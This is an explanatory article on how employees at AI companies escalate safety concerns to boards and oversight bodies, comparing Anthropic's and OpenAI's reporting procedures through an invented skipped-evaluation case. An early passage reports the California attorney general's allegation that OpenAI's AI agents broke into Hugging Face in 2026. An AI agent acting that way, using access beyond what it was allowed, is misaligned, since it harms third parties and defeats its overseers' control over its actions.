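# Employee channels for escalating safety concerns to boards and oversight bodies at AI companies

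## What an escalation channel is and where it can fail

An escalation channel is a defined route by which an employee's concern reaches someone above or outside the ordinary management line. The concern may be about a model that misbehaves in testing, weak security, or a safety test that nobody ran. When the channel works, the concern reaches an oversight body, meaning a board, board committee, trust or panel with formal authority to supervise the company's management. Banks, hospitals and nuclear plants have run such channels for years. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, set theirs up more recently.

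Directors of an AI company see little of its technical work firsthand. Most serve part-time, and much of what they know about a new model comes from the executives who decide when to release it. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases, and the committee also has regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams. An escalation channel gives employees a way to raise concerns when such a briefing is wrong or leaves something out.

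California sued OpenAI in November 2026. That summer, the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 incidents and blamed a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, but they raise the question of which employees saw trouble coming and whom they told.

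### An example: the skipped evaluation

The following case is invented, though each step in it is ordinary.

A developer plans to release a new model on a Thursday. The developer's published safety framework requires testing how much the final version could help someone break into computer systems. The evaluation team ran this test two months ago on an earlier version. Engineers have since trained the model further, and it now writes noticeably better code. Repeating the test takes six working days. On the Friday before the release, an engineer on the evaluation team learns that nobody has scheduled the repeat.

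The employee tells her manager, who is the first person who can stop the concern from going further. He may judge that the old result was so far below the danger threshold that repeating the test would change nothing, and she may hear no more about it. Or he may save it for Tuesday's team meeting, and by then the launch announcement is ready.

Suppose he passes it on immediately. The head of evaluations has a dozen other release items to close and writes "cyber evaluation complete (earlier version)" on the launch checklist. The entry is accurate, but a reader who does not know how much the model has changed will think the testing is finished.

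The checklist then goes to an internal safety panel. At OpenAI, this panel is the Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or deployment, and staff may take the resulting decisions to this group, with the board's safety committee overseeing them. The wording allows this but doesn't require it, so some decisions could presumably go to neither body. In the invented company, the panel's chair has twenty minutes to review the whole release and accepts the checklist.

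The engineer next writes to the compliance office. A lawyer there decides that she has raised a technical dispute and forwards her message to the head of evaluations, whose checklist entry she is complaining about.

The chief executive hears of the concern and could postpone the release, but decides that monitoring after launch will cover the risk. The executive who briefs the board's safety committee gives the concern one line on a slide. The committee's chair could call a special meeting but sees no need for one from that line, and the next regular meeting is two weeks after the release.

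Any of the seven people who handled the concern could have stopped, softened or delayed it without acting in bad faith. Delay probably does the most harm in a case like this, because the test was supposed to inform a scheduled decision. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them, though it can withdraw a model that it serves only from its own computers.

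### The kinds of channel

The engineer used two channels, her manager and the compliance office. Companies may offer several others, and an employee can always write a letter.

| Channel | What it is | Who can stop a report there |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The employee's supervisor, or that person's supervisor | Anyone in the management line |
| Compliance office | Lawyers and investigators on the company's staff who look into possible breaches of law or company rules | Whoever sorts the incoming cases, and the executive to whom the office answers |
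| Hotline | A phone or web service, often with an outside vendor operating it, that gives staff the option of anonymity | The employee who receives the vendor's reports |
| Designated director | A board member whom the company has named to receive concerns | That director |
| Ombudsperson | A neutral person outside the management line who hears concerns in confidence and helps to resolve or escalate them | The ombudsperson, or executives who disregard the advice |
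| Direct letter | A message to a director of the employee's choice, outside any procedure | The director, or an assistant who opens the mail |

A hotline run by an outside vendor looks more independent than it is, because the vendor's operators write down what the caller says and pass it to someone at the company, who decides what to do with it. The important details of any hotline, including OpenAI's Integrity Line, are who receives the reports and where a report goes if it is about that person.

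Direct letters need no procedure, so staff can still send them when formal channels are missing or distrusted, but no procedure obliges a director to answer. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI had dismissed all three writers the week before, and they published the letter, so it served as a protest as well as a report.

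Companies often say that a hotline "reports to the board", which can mean either of two arrangements. In one, the employee's own account goes to a director or a board committee. In the other, the hotline's operators give the board summary figures, such as fourteen reports this quarter, eleven closed, and an average of 23 days to close. Directors then know roughly how busy the hotline is, but the skipped evaluation would appear only as one of the eleven closed reports. A useful test is whether a director reads the employee's words without someone inside the company first deciding whether to pass them on. Many arrangements fall in between, with the operators passing on whatever they consider serious.

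Some filtering is arguably reasonable. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and its directors cannot read every complaint about expenses or a rude team leader. The main concern is whether the person filtering reports answers to the executives whose decisions the reports are about. A company can exempt some subjects from the filter, such as a missed safety test before a release.

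### Anonymity and confidentiality

A report is anonymous if nobody at the company can learn who made it, and confidential if a few people know but must not tell anyone else. Staff often treat the two as the same, and company policies do not always explain the difference.

Anonymity protects people who do technical safety work less than it appears to. To be useful, the engineer's report has to name the model, the version tested, the date of the test and the later gain in coding ability. Perhaps eight people know all of that. Three of them were in the meeting where the schedule came up, and one of those three objected. The head of evaluations can quickly work out who wrote the report, even if the hotline vendor keeps its promise. Records of who opened which test results may narrow the field further.

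An employee reporting anonymously could leave out details that might identify her. But if the report says only that a team had not completed a required safety test, an investigator who doesn't know which test or model was involved can do little except ask around, which draws attention to the evaluation team anyway. Some hotlines let the vendor relay questions to the anonymous employee. This helps because she can give details gradually and stop when she feels exposed, though each answer makes her easier to identify.

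A confidential report lets the investigator talk properly with the employee and know whom to protect. But she has to rely on the discretion of a few people, whose duties may not be to her. A company lawyer represents the company, for example, and an engineer may not realise this when she gives her name. An anonymous report can make retaliation harder to prove, because an employee who is later punished for it will generally have to show that her manager knew or suspected who wrote it.

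### Law, policy and judgement

The lawyer classified the engineer's message as a technical dispute, and that determined where the message went. Safety concerns at AI companies fall into three classes, and small changes to the facts could put the skipped evaluation in any of them.

If the company has told a regulator that it ran the test on the final version, the concern is about a breach of law. If the company has made no such claim but its own framework requires the test, the concern is about a breach of company policy. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on catastrophic risk. If the framework leaves the choice of tests to management, and management chose one that the engineer thinks is too weak, nobody has broken a rule, and the concern is a disagreement between her and her managers about risk.

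In California, a breach of company policy can also be a breach of law, because the state's frontier AI statute, SB 53, penalizes developers that don't follow their own published safety plans. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the statute by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quoted the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Penalties could run into the millions of dollars. An engineer in California who reports a skipped test may therefore be reporting a breach of law, and she and the lawyer who reads her message may not realize it.

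Existing channels are least suited to disagreements about risk. Compliance offices and hotlines were developed for fraud and misconduct, where an investigator can establish what happened and compare it with a rule. An investigator can't do the same with an opinion that a threshold is too high. Yet these disagreements may well have the most at stake. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, describing to NPR what could split Anthropic's leadership, imagined a dispute over whether to "hold off for a couple of months to do extra tests".

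### Retaliation and at-will employment

Retaliation is adverse treatment of an employee for raising a concern. Dismissal is the most obvious form. An employer can also retaliate less visibly, through a poor review, a smaller bonus, removal from a project or loss of access to a model, and can offer an innocent explanation for each.

Most US employment is at will, which means the employer can dismiss an employee at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids that reason. A worker who wants to challenge a dismissal therefore needs a statute or contract that covers her case. Statutes protect only some reports, and a report to the company's own board does not always have the protection that a report to a regulator has. A worker who reported a disagreement about risk, when no rule was broken, has the weakest claim.

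The money at stake is unusually large. NPR estimated the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion after the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Dismissed employees commonly lose their unvested shares, which they do not yet own outright. Their colleagues also hold shares and may resent anyone whose report delays a release. Even without a threat, uncertainty about the rules can keep people from speaking up. Korbak and colleagues wrote that after their dismissal everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

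### The bodies above management at OpenAI and Anthropic

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, and can replace its directors at any time. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a model release. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The other members named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and the Foundation added the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. Kolter is not on the company's board, but Fortune (2025) reported that he can attend all its meetings as an observer. OpenAI's June 2026 list of the Foundation's board included Sam Altman, the chief executive, so a report to the full board would reach him, but a report to the committee need not.

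Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the trustees in October as Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat vacant. The trustees advise management on major decisions, but their formal power is over who sits on the board, so a trustee who received a report would have to act by advising management or through the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the president, Daniela Amodei, as board chair and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a director. A report to the whole board therefore goes to the two executives most likely to have approved the release.

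### Four questions

The same four questions apply to any channel, at an AI company or elsewhere.

1. Who receives a report? The answer should be a named person or office, along with whoever takes over when that person is the subject of the report.
2. Who can intercept it? This means everyone who can stop, soften or delay the report before it reaches the oversight body, including people whom the written procedure does not mention, such as the executive who prepares the slides.
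3. Is the channel used? Published counts help, but a count of zero is hard to read. Staff may have had no concerns, or they may have had no faith in the channel, or not known that it existed.
4. Is the reporter protected? The law gives part of the answer. The rest lies in what became of people who reported, and there the evidence is often in dispute, since an employer who dismisses someone after a report will usually give another reason.

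## Anthropic's reporting policy for breaches of its scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has its own escalation channel, which is only for concerns that the company is breaking the RSP. Employees can file these noncompliance reports without showing that anyone has broken a law. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who implements the RSP, interprets it, and approves decisions to develop and deploy models. Many reports would therefore go to the person whose decision they question, and several of Anthropic's changes to the channel address this problem.

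### The commitment in successive versions

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In 2024 it announced that employees could report concerns about the RSP anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders asked who handled the complaints and what happened when the details of a report revealed who wrote it, but Anthropic kept the procedure private until December 2025.

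Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied before the 2026 rewrite, let staff report potential breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic committed to protecting them from retaliation and to creating a way to escalate reports about the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. For all other reports, the board relied on the RSO, who was to update it regularly on substantial cases and overall trends but could leave out cases they considered insubstantial.

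Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on July 8. Staff can now choose who receives their report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, take corrective action if it confirms the breach, and document the report and findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, "whether substantiated or not". If it finds that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also notify the public. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, "at least one recipient will be a member of the Board".

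This clause gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust no role. Anthropic regularly briefs the trustees on matters related to its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers its models pose. The company could mention an employee's report in one of those briefings but has not promised to.

The rewrite also changed what an employee can report as a breach. Anthropic now describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments", so missing one does not breach the RSP if the company discloses it. Anthropic also does not commit unconditionally to following its own industry-wide recommendations. Most of the remaining firm duties are procedural, such as publishing Risk Reports on time and sharing staff feedback with the board. The company also makes a few promises to delay development under stated conditions,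 such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast has to tie that concern to one of these duties or promises to report it through the channel.

Employees are an important check on the new system. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, noted that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Staff who have seen the underlying work can tell whether a Risk Report describes it accurately. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the fully unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Version 3.4 lowered the minimum to 200 employees, under 4 percent of the 5,300 that NPR counted. The rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. That is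 a fair reason, but fewer people can now spot a misleading omission.

None of the changes that Anthropic logged between versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the RSP touches the noncompliance clause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists recent RSP changes to capability thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and the review of Risk Reports. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), a record from an automated service that monitors company terms, reports that Anthropic's RSP web page later carried the date August 14. That date may reflect only the posting of new documents.

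### The two published procedures

The RSP contains only the commitment. The procedure for making a report is in a separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic first published a version of it in December 2025, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, described in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). According to AIWI, Anthropic used NAVEX, an outside vendor, for anonymous reports, which went to Jared Kaplan, the RSO at the time, and a report about Kaplan's own behavior went to the company's President.

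A single executive received each report and decided whether to investigate it. The board received periodic updates, but no one had to bring a report to the directors by a fixed date.

Anthropic revised the procedure internally in February 2026 and posted the new text on March 24. Anthropic (2026) described the revision in its log of RSP updates as expanding the reporting channels, adding a way to ask informally about possible violations, and bringing the procedure into line with version 3.0.

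| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | The RSO | The RSO, or another senior leader whom the reporter names |
| Recipient if the report concerns the RSO | The President | At least one board member, under the RSP |
| Investigation | The recipient decides whether to investigate | Anthropic promises a prompt investigation |
| What the board learns | Periodic updates | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of substantiated ones that involve a material safety risk |
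| Informal questions | No defined route | A route for inquiries, separate from reports |

The quarterly updates probably help an employee who reports a breach more than the wider choice of recipients does, because a recipient who dismisses a report now knows that the directors will hear of it within about three months and may ask why. Anthropic has not said whether directors read the employee's own account or only a line in a summary, and a summary that described the skipped test as a resolved scheduling question would satisfy the commitment. The updates are not purely voluntary, since California's frontier AI statute also requires large developers to share internal safety reports with their directors each quarter.

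### One report under the current procedure

If the engineer in the invented case worked at Anthropic, her original concern, a missed test of a model's hacking ability, might not qualify. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research, but none for cyberattacks.

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on Thursday without running a test that measures help with biological weapons, although its last Risk Report said it runs this test on the final version of every model. In the RSP, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with such descriptions or else to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in later Risk Reports. The skipped test is a potential breach, which is enough for an employee to report it. But management could answer that it will disclose the deviation in the next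 Risk Report. That might well satisfy the RSP, and it would not delay the release.

She may begin by asking someone who works on the RSP whether the rule applies. A quick answer can clear up a misunderstanding at little risk to her, and someone unsure of the rules may be unwilling to start with a formal complaint. But under the revised procedure, an informal conversation does not count as a report, so if the colleague wrongly reassures her, Anthropic has no duty to investigate and the conversation will not appear in the board's quarterly update.

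She can report by email or through the hotline, and can do so anonymously. Under the procedure, she is supposed to leave out technical details. Anthropic presumably wants to keep model secrets out of a system that an outside vendor may operate, but the rule weakens her case. She argues that the model has improved so much since the last test that the old result no longer means anything, and her evidence is technical. Someone will have to get that evidence from her afterwards, through the hotline if she reported anonymously.

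A case manager passes the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), unless the employee has named another senior leader to receive it. If the investigation that follows supports the report, Anthropic must take corrective action that it considers proportionate, such as running a test before a release.

The next step depends on how the company classifies the report. An investigator who accepts that the old result was comfortably below the danger threshold may call the report unsubstantiated, or may agree that the test was missed but find no material safety risk. In either case, the board hears of it only in the quarterly update, possibly long after the release. Anthropic has not promised to hold a release while it investigates, and it has not defined "promptly" as a number of days. If an engineer submits a report on a Friday about a release the following Thursday, a timely response depends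 on whether the recipient is willing to call the chief executive over the weekend.

Only two or three people handle this report before it reaches the board, compared with the seven who handled her concern when she went through her manager. They can still delay it or describe it badly, but under the RSP they can't keep it from the directors altogether.

If an employee reports noncompliance and her manager then gives her a poor review, the procedure directs her to complain to a manager or to the People team (human resources). Neither is independent of the management line, and the manager she would normally approach is the one she is complaining about. She could instead file a second noncompliance report about the review. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to protect reporters, so retaliation is a breach of the policy. The board would then hear of it in the quarterly update.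 Few people in her position would think of this, since the procedure directs them elsewhere.

### When the chief executive made the decision

The procedure gives staff no direct route to the board or the Trust, except for reports about the RSO. This gap matters most when the concern is about a decision by Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

Under version 3.4, he and the RSO give final approval to each Risk Report and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then share the decision with the board and the Trust. They need approval from both bodies only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

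Suppose the two executives approve a Risk Report that calls the danger acceptable in its own right. An employee who worked on the report believes that the comparison with rivals was the real reason for their decision, and that someone cut it from the draft to avoid asking the board and the Trust. If she is right, this is a serious breach, because the executives made a decision that belonged partly to the board and the Trust. Proving it is hard, because it requires showing what persuaded two people.

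By default, her report goes to one of those two. She can name another senior leader, but that person very likely answers to the chief executive and would have to investigate him. Her best course is to make clear that the report is also about the RSO, who signed the approval, because Anthropic must then include a board member among the recipients.

Anthropic has not said that the director who receives such reports must be independent. The December 2025 procedure sent them to the President, Daniela Amodei, who is a director and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He is also a director, so a report about his own decision could go to him without breaking the rule as written. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose him, but adding the word "independent" to the rule would exclude both siblings. The rule on board members does not apply if the chief executive acted alone, for example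 by overruling the RSO.

An employee might do better to use the Risk Report process. Anthropic asks staff for feedback on each draft and sends that feedback to the board and the Trust with the approved report. An objection submitted this way may therefore reach the trustees in writing, which the noncompliance procedure does not offer. However, the feedback reaches them after the decision, and the two executives who made the decision send it.

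Trustees who read such an objection could respond by having the Trust request an external review of the Risk Report, which it has been able to do since April 2026. The Trust also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewer. It had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

If all of this fails, the employee could go public. Anthropic says in the RSP that it will not impose non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. She would still be bound by her ordinary duty of confidentiality, and the technical details that would prove her point are probably confidential.

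### Outside assessments

Until December 2025, outsiders had to judge Anthropic's arrangements mainly by the company's own descriptions. In a 2025 survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Anthropic said that it had a policy that was not public and that it expected to share more soon (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Its website named three main channels for staff safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

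Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives Anthropic a score of 4.7, OpenAI 4.8 and Google 4.9, with no other company above 2.2. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar overall scores but differ widely by category. Anthropic scored 10 for the range of people its policy protected and 0 for how easily those people could find it, while OpenAI scored 3 and 10 on the same measures. The scores cover whistleblowing policies in general, and the RSP procedure is only part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's scores also rest partly on its survey answers.

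AIWI cautiously welcomed the December procedure. Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish such a document, after OpenAI, and in AIWI's view the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, made the same point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Regulation may have played a part, however, because California's statute requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel was to take effect two weeks after AIWI wrote. AIWI also credited Anthropic with being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system and having outsiders review it, though AIWI had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

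AIWI's main reservation was that the policy covers only some kinds of misconduct. Anthropic handles breaches of law and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published, and AIWI found the relationship between them confusing. One missed test can fall under both kinds of policy, so an employee could reasonably pick the wrong one. AIWI also wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects internal RSP reports from retaliation, and which research partners and other outside workers could use the channel, since Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members but appeared to include some partners.

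AIWI welcomed the policy but also warned about internal channels in general, citing figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report securities fraud. In 75 percent of successful SEC cases in 2021, the person had first reported inside the company. In 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, the victim had reported internally. The second figure is high partly because employers seldom know who has gone only to a regulator, so they have few chances to punish those people. Still, it shows that reporting internally exposes people to retaliation and that a promise of protection needs someone to enforce it.

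AIWI promised a detailed evaluation of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. It published its findings on OpenAI in January 2026, and its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic changed its procedure the following month, so the ranking doesn't account for that change.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to AIWI. The February revision removed one of the clearest weaknesses of the December text, which let the recipient decide whether to investigate. But Anthropic did not mention AIWI or any other critic when it posted the new procedure in March.

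### Evidence of use

There appears to be no published count of noncompliance reports. Under the RSP, these counts go to the board, and Anthropic may tell the public about a report only if it has substantiated it and found a material safety risk. AIWI noted that Anthropic had informally shared some information on use of the reporting process when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed its work under the RSP. AIWI urged the company to publish such information regularly, perhaps redacted, and suggested tracking measures such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation, and reporters' satisfaction with the process.

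A total count of reports would leave out concerns that staff raise informally. One Anthropic employee has written that in practice they would post a concern about the RSP in a suitable Slack channel. If many colleagues do the same, a low count could mean that staff argue about breaches openly and rarely need the formal process. The share of anonymous reports would help show whether staff trust the formal process, since people who trust it are more willing to give their names.

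Anthropic has disclosed breaches of the RSP, though not as results of staff reports. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic listed four shortfalls:

- It completed one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the RSP, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
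- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best.
- In one field, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the RSP called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better compliance tracking and more flexible rules. For example, it extended the evaluation interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. That may have been sensible, but it shows that an employee could correctly report late evaluations and see the company extend the deadline rather than change its practice.

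The August 2026 Risk Report contained a larger disclosure. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. In the RSP, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections, including such filters, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Automatic monitoring, an audit or an employee could find a gap like this, but outsiders would learn something about the reporting channel only if an employee had found it. Anthropic says it will commission an outside review of its RSP procedures about once a year. A reviewer with access to the case files could count how many of its known breaches began with a staff report.

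## OpenAI's Integrity Line and Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI accepts a wider range of safety concerns through its internal channel than Anthropic does. An employee can report that a model seems unsafe, or that a launch process has a gap, without pointing to a broken rule. But OpenAI has promised less about where the report goes next. Anthropic must update its directors every quarter on all noncompliance reports, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board.

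### From a hotline to a written policy

In April 2024, OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an option for staff who prefer not to go to their manager, HR, Compliance or the legal team. In October 2024, after a public dispute over the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign, the company published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy.

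In that first policy, OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate alleged misconduct and had a process for taking certain categories of concern directly to the board's Audit Committee. It sent concerns about business or policy decisions, expressly including research plans and product launches, to the teams in charge of the subject. If an engineer thought a launch was unsafe, her complaint would have gone to the people running the launch, unless she could allege a breach of law or company policy. OpenAI set no deadlines and gave feedback case by case to people who had given their names.

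OpenAI's policy of January 12, 2026 has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's published safety framework), gaps in launch processes and weak protections against known misuse. Compliance now coordinates the handling of reports, which previously relied heavily on the legal team. The policy also adds some deadlines and names the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as a possible recipient of reports.

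Two of the changes weakened the policy's text. In 2024 OpenAI forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 policy has no such rule, only an assurance that the company cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone. Colleagues are more likely to recognize an engineer from what she reports than from metadata, so the old rule addressed the greater danger. OpenAI also replaced the process for taking some cases directly to the Audit Committee with a statement that it "may" notify the committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

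### The two tracks

The 2026 policy sends a report down one of two tracks.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy, and health and safety risks at work | Possible harm from OpenAI's products, models or services |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject experts |
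| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Formal investigation | Yes | No |
| Timing | Acknowledgment within about two business days, and normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Board body | Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | SSC, if Compliance judges it appropriate |

On the misconduct track, an investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether someone broke a rule. The investigator then takes the findings to HR and "the appropriate manager", who has a say in the outcome and any discipline. For complaints such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated. OpenAI's examples of such complaints do not include AI safety.

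OpenAI wants staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, because resolving them requires a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing so, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC.

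There is a reasonable case for keeping these reviews informal, because a researcher who thinks a threshold is too high is not accusing anyone, and a formal investigation would treat colleagues as suspects for reaching a different judgement. Compliance's standard also suits some cases well. In the skipped-evaluation example, the safety panel approved the release without knowing how much the model had changed, so Compliance could send the question back to the panel.

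The same standard does little to help an engineer who believes that fully informed executives are accepting too much risk. If Compliance finds that the right people made the decision knowing the facts, the review ends.

OpenAI describes a check for conflicts of interest only on the misconduct track, and it does not require the experts on a safety concern to come from outside the team involved. In a dispute about a hacking test, the obvious expert is the head of evaluations, who wrote the misleading checklist entry.

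The wording of an employee's report may determine which track it takes. OpenAI counts a breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, so a report that someone forgot a test would normally go to Compliance as a safety concern. A breach of law is misconduct regardless of intent, so an engineer in California who cites SB 53 when reporting the missed test has a good claim to an investigation with deadlines. If she doesn't mention the statute, she may get an informal review instead.

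### What staff cannot do under the policy

The channels OpenAI lists all lead to employees (managers, Compliance, HR, lawyers and security investigators), and none leads directly to the SSC. The policy also describes no appeal for someone who disagrees with Compliance's conclusion. Their remaining option inside the company would be to write directly to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

For the summer 2025 edition of its index of AI companies' safety practices, Future of Life Institute asked developers who could receive a whistleblower's report. OpenAI included a board member or board committee in its answer, and gave the same answer that winter. Neither version of OpenAI's policy mentions this route. OpenAI presents its lists of channels as examples, so the answer may be accurate, but an employee who relied on the policy would not know the option existed.

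There is a similar gap on outside disclosure. Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection and added a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its 2026 policy protects reports to public authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, and does not require staff to tell the company first. The policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there protects some public disclosures, for example where the danger is imminent.

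The policy also lists creating or using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI has ordinary reasons for this, since it must keep records for litigation and protect its technology from theft. But employees who distrust the official route often talk first to a few colleagues, perhaps in an encrypted chat on their own phones, and under this policy the chat could itself be misconduct that those colleagues are expected to report. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 gave staff more reason to ask how strictly the company interprets such rules.

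OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, including subtle treatment such as isolating someone who has spoken up. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is presumably how a manager would describe a poor review meant to punish an engineer.

### AIWI's assessment and OpenAI's reply

AIWI had evaluated the 2024 policy with the help of outside specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. It found seven priority problems that were likely to deter well-informed staff. One was that the legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, largely controlled the process. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and compared them with the new policy in January 2026. It preliminarily counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partly addressed, including 3 of the 5 it considered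 critical.

The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety and the new deadlines. The deadlines deserve less credit than AIWI gave them, because they appear only in the procedure for misconduct. The policy sets no deadline for replying to an AI safety concern.

AIWI's remaining objections were substantial:

- OpenAI has not made its promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require.
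- It has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to withhold discussions of a report, which could weaken an employee's case if she sued for retaliation.
- It has not explained how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and senior executives.
- The requirement that a reporter consent before the company shares her identity appears only in the EU appendix.
- Nothing in the policy shows that anyone measures how well the system works or reports on its use to the board.

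AIWI also compared the policy with California's requirements and found no commitment to monthly updates for people who report concerns, quarterly reports to directors or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It acknowledged that OpenAI might do these things without having written them down.

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received the findings. AIWI records no response from OpenAI to the remaining objections, though it planned a fuller evaluation and promised to let OpenAI comment first. OpenAI has addressed independence in one other place, telling the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can open investigations, including into senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. These powers help someone who reports misconduct, but they may not help someone with a safety concern, which OpenAI reviews without a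 formal investigation.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, raised OpenAI's score for policy quality to 5.4 out of 10, partly because of full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, which AIWI could not find in the policy. It scored zero on anonymous two-way communication, although the policy states that OpenAI can exchange messages with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. The scores are useful for rough comparisons but unreliable on individual features.

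### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

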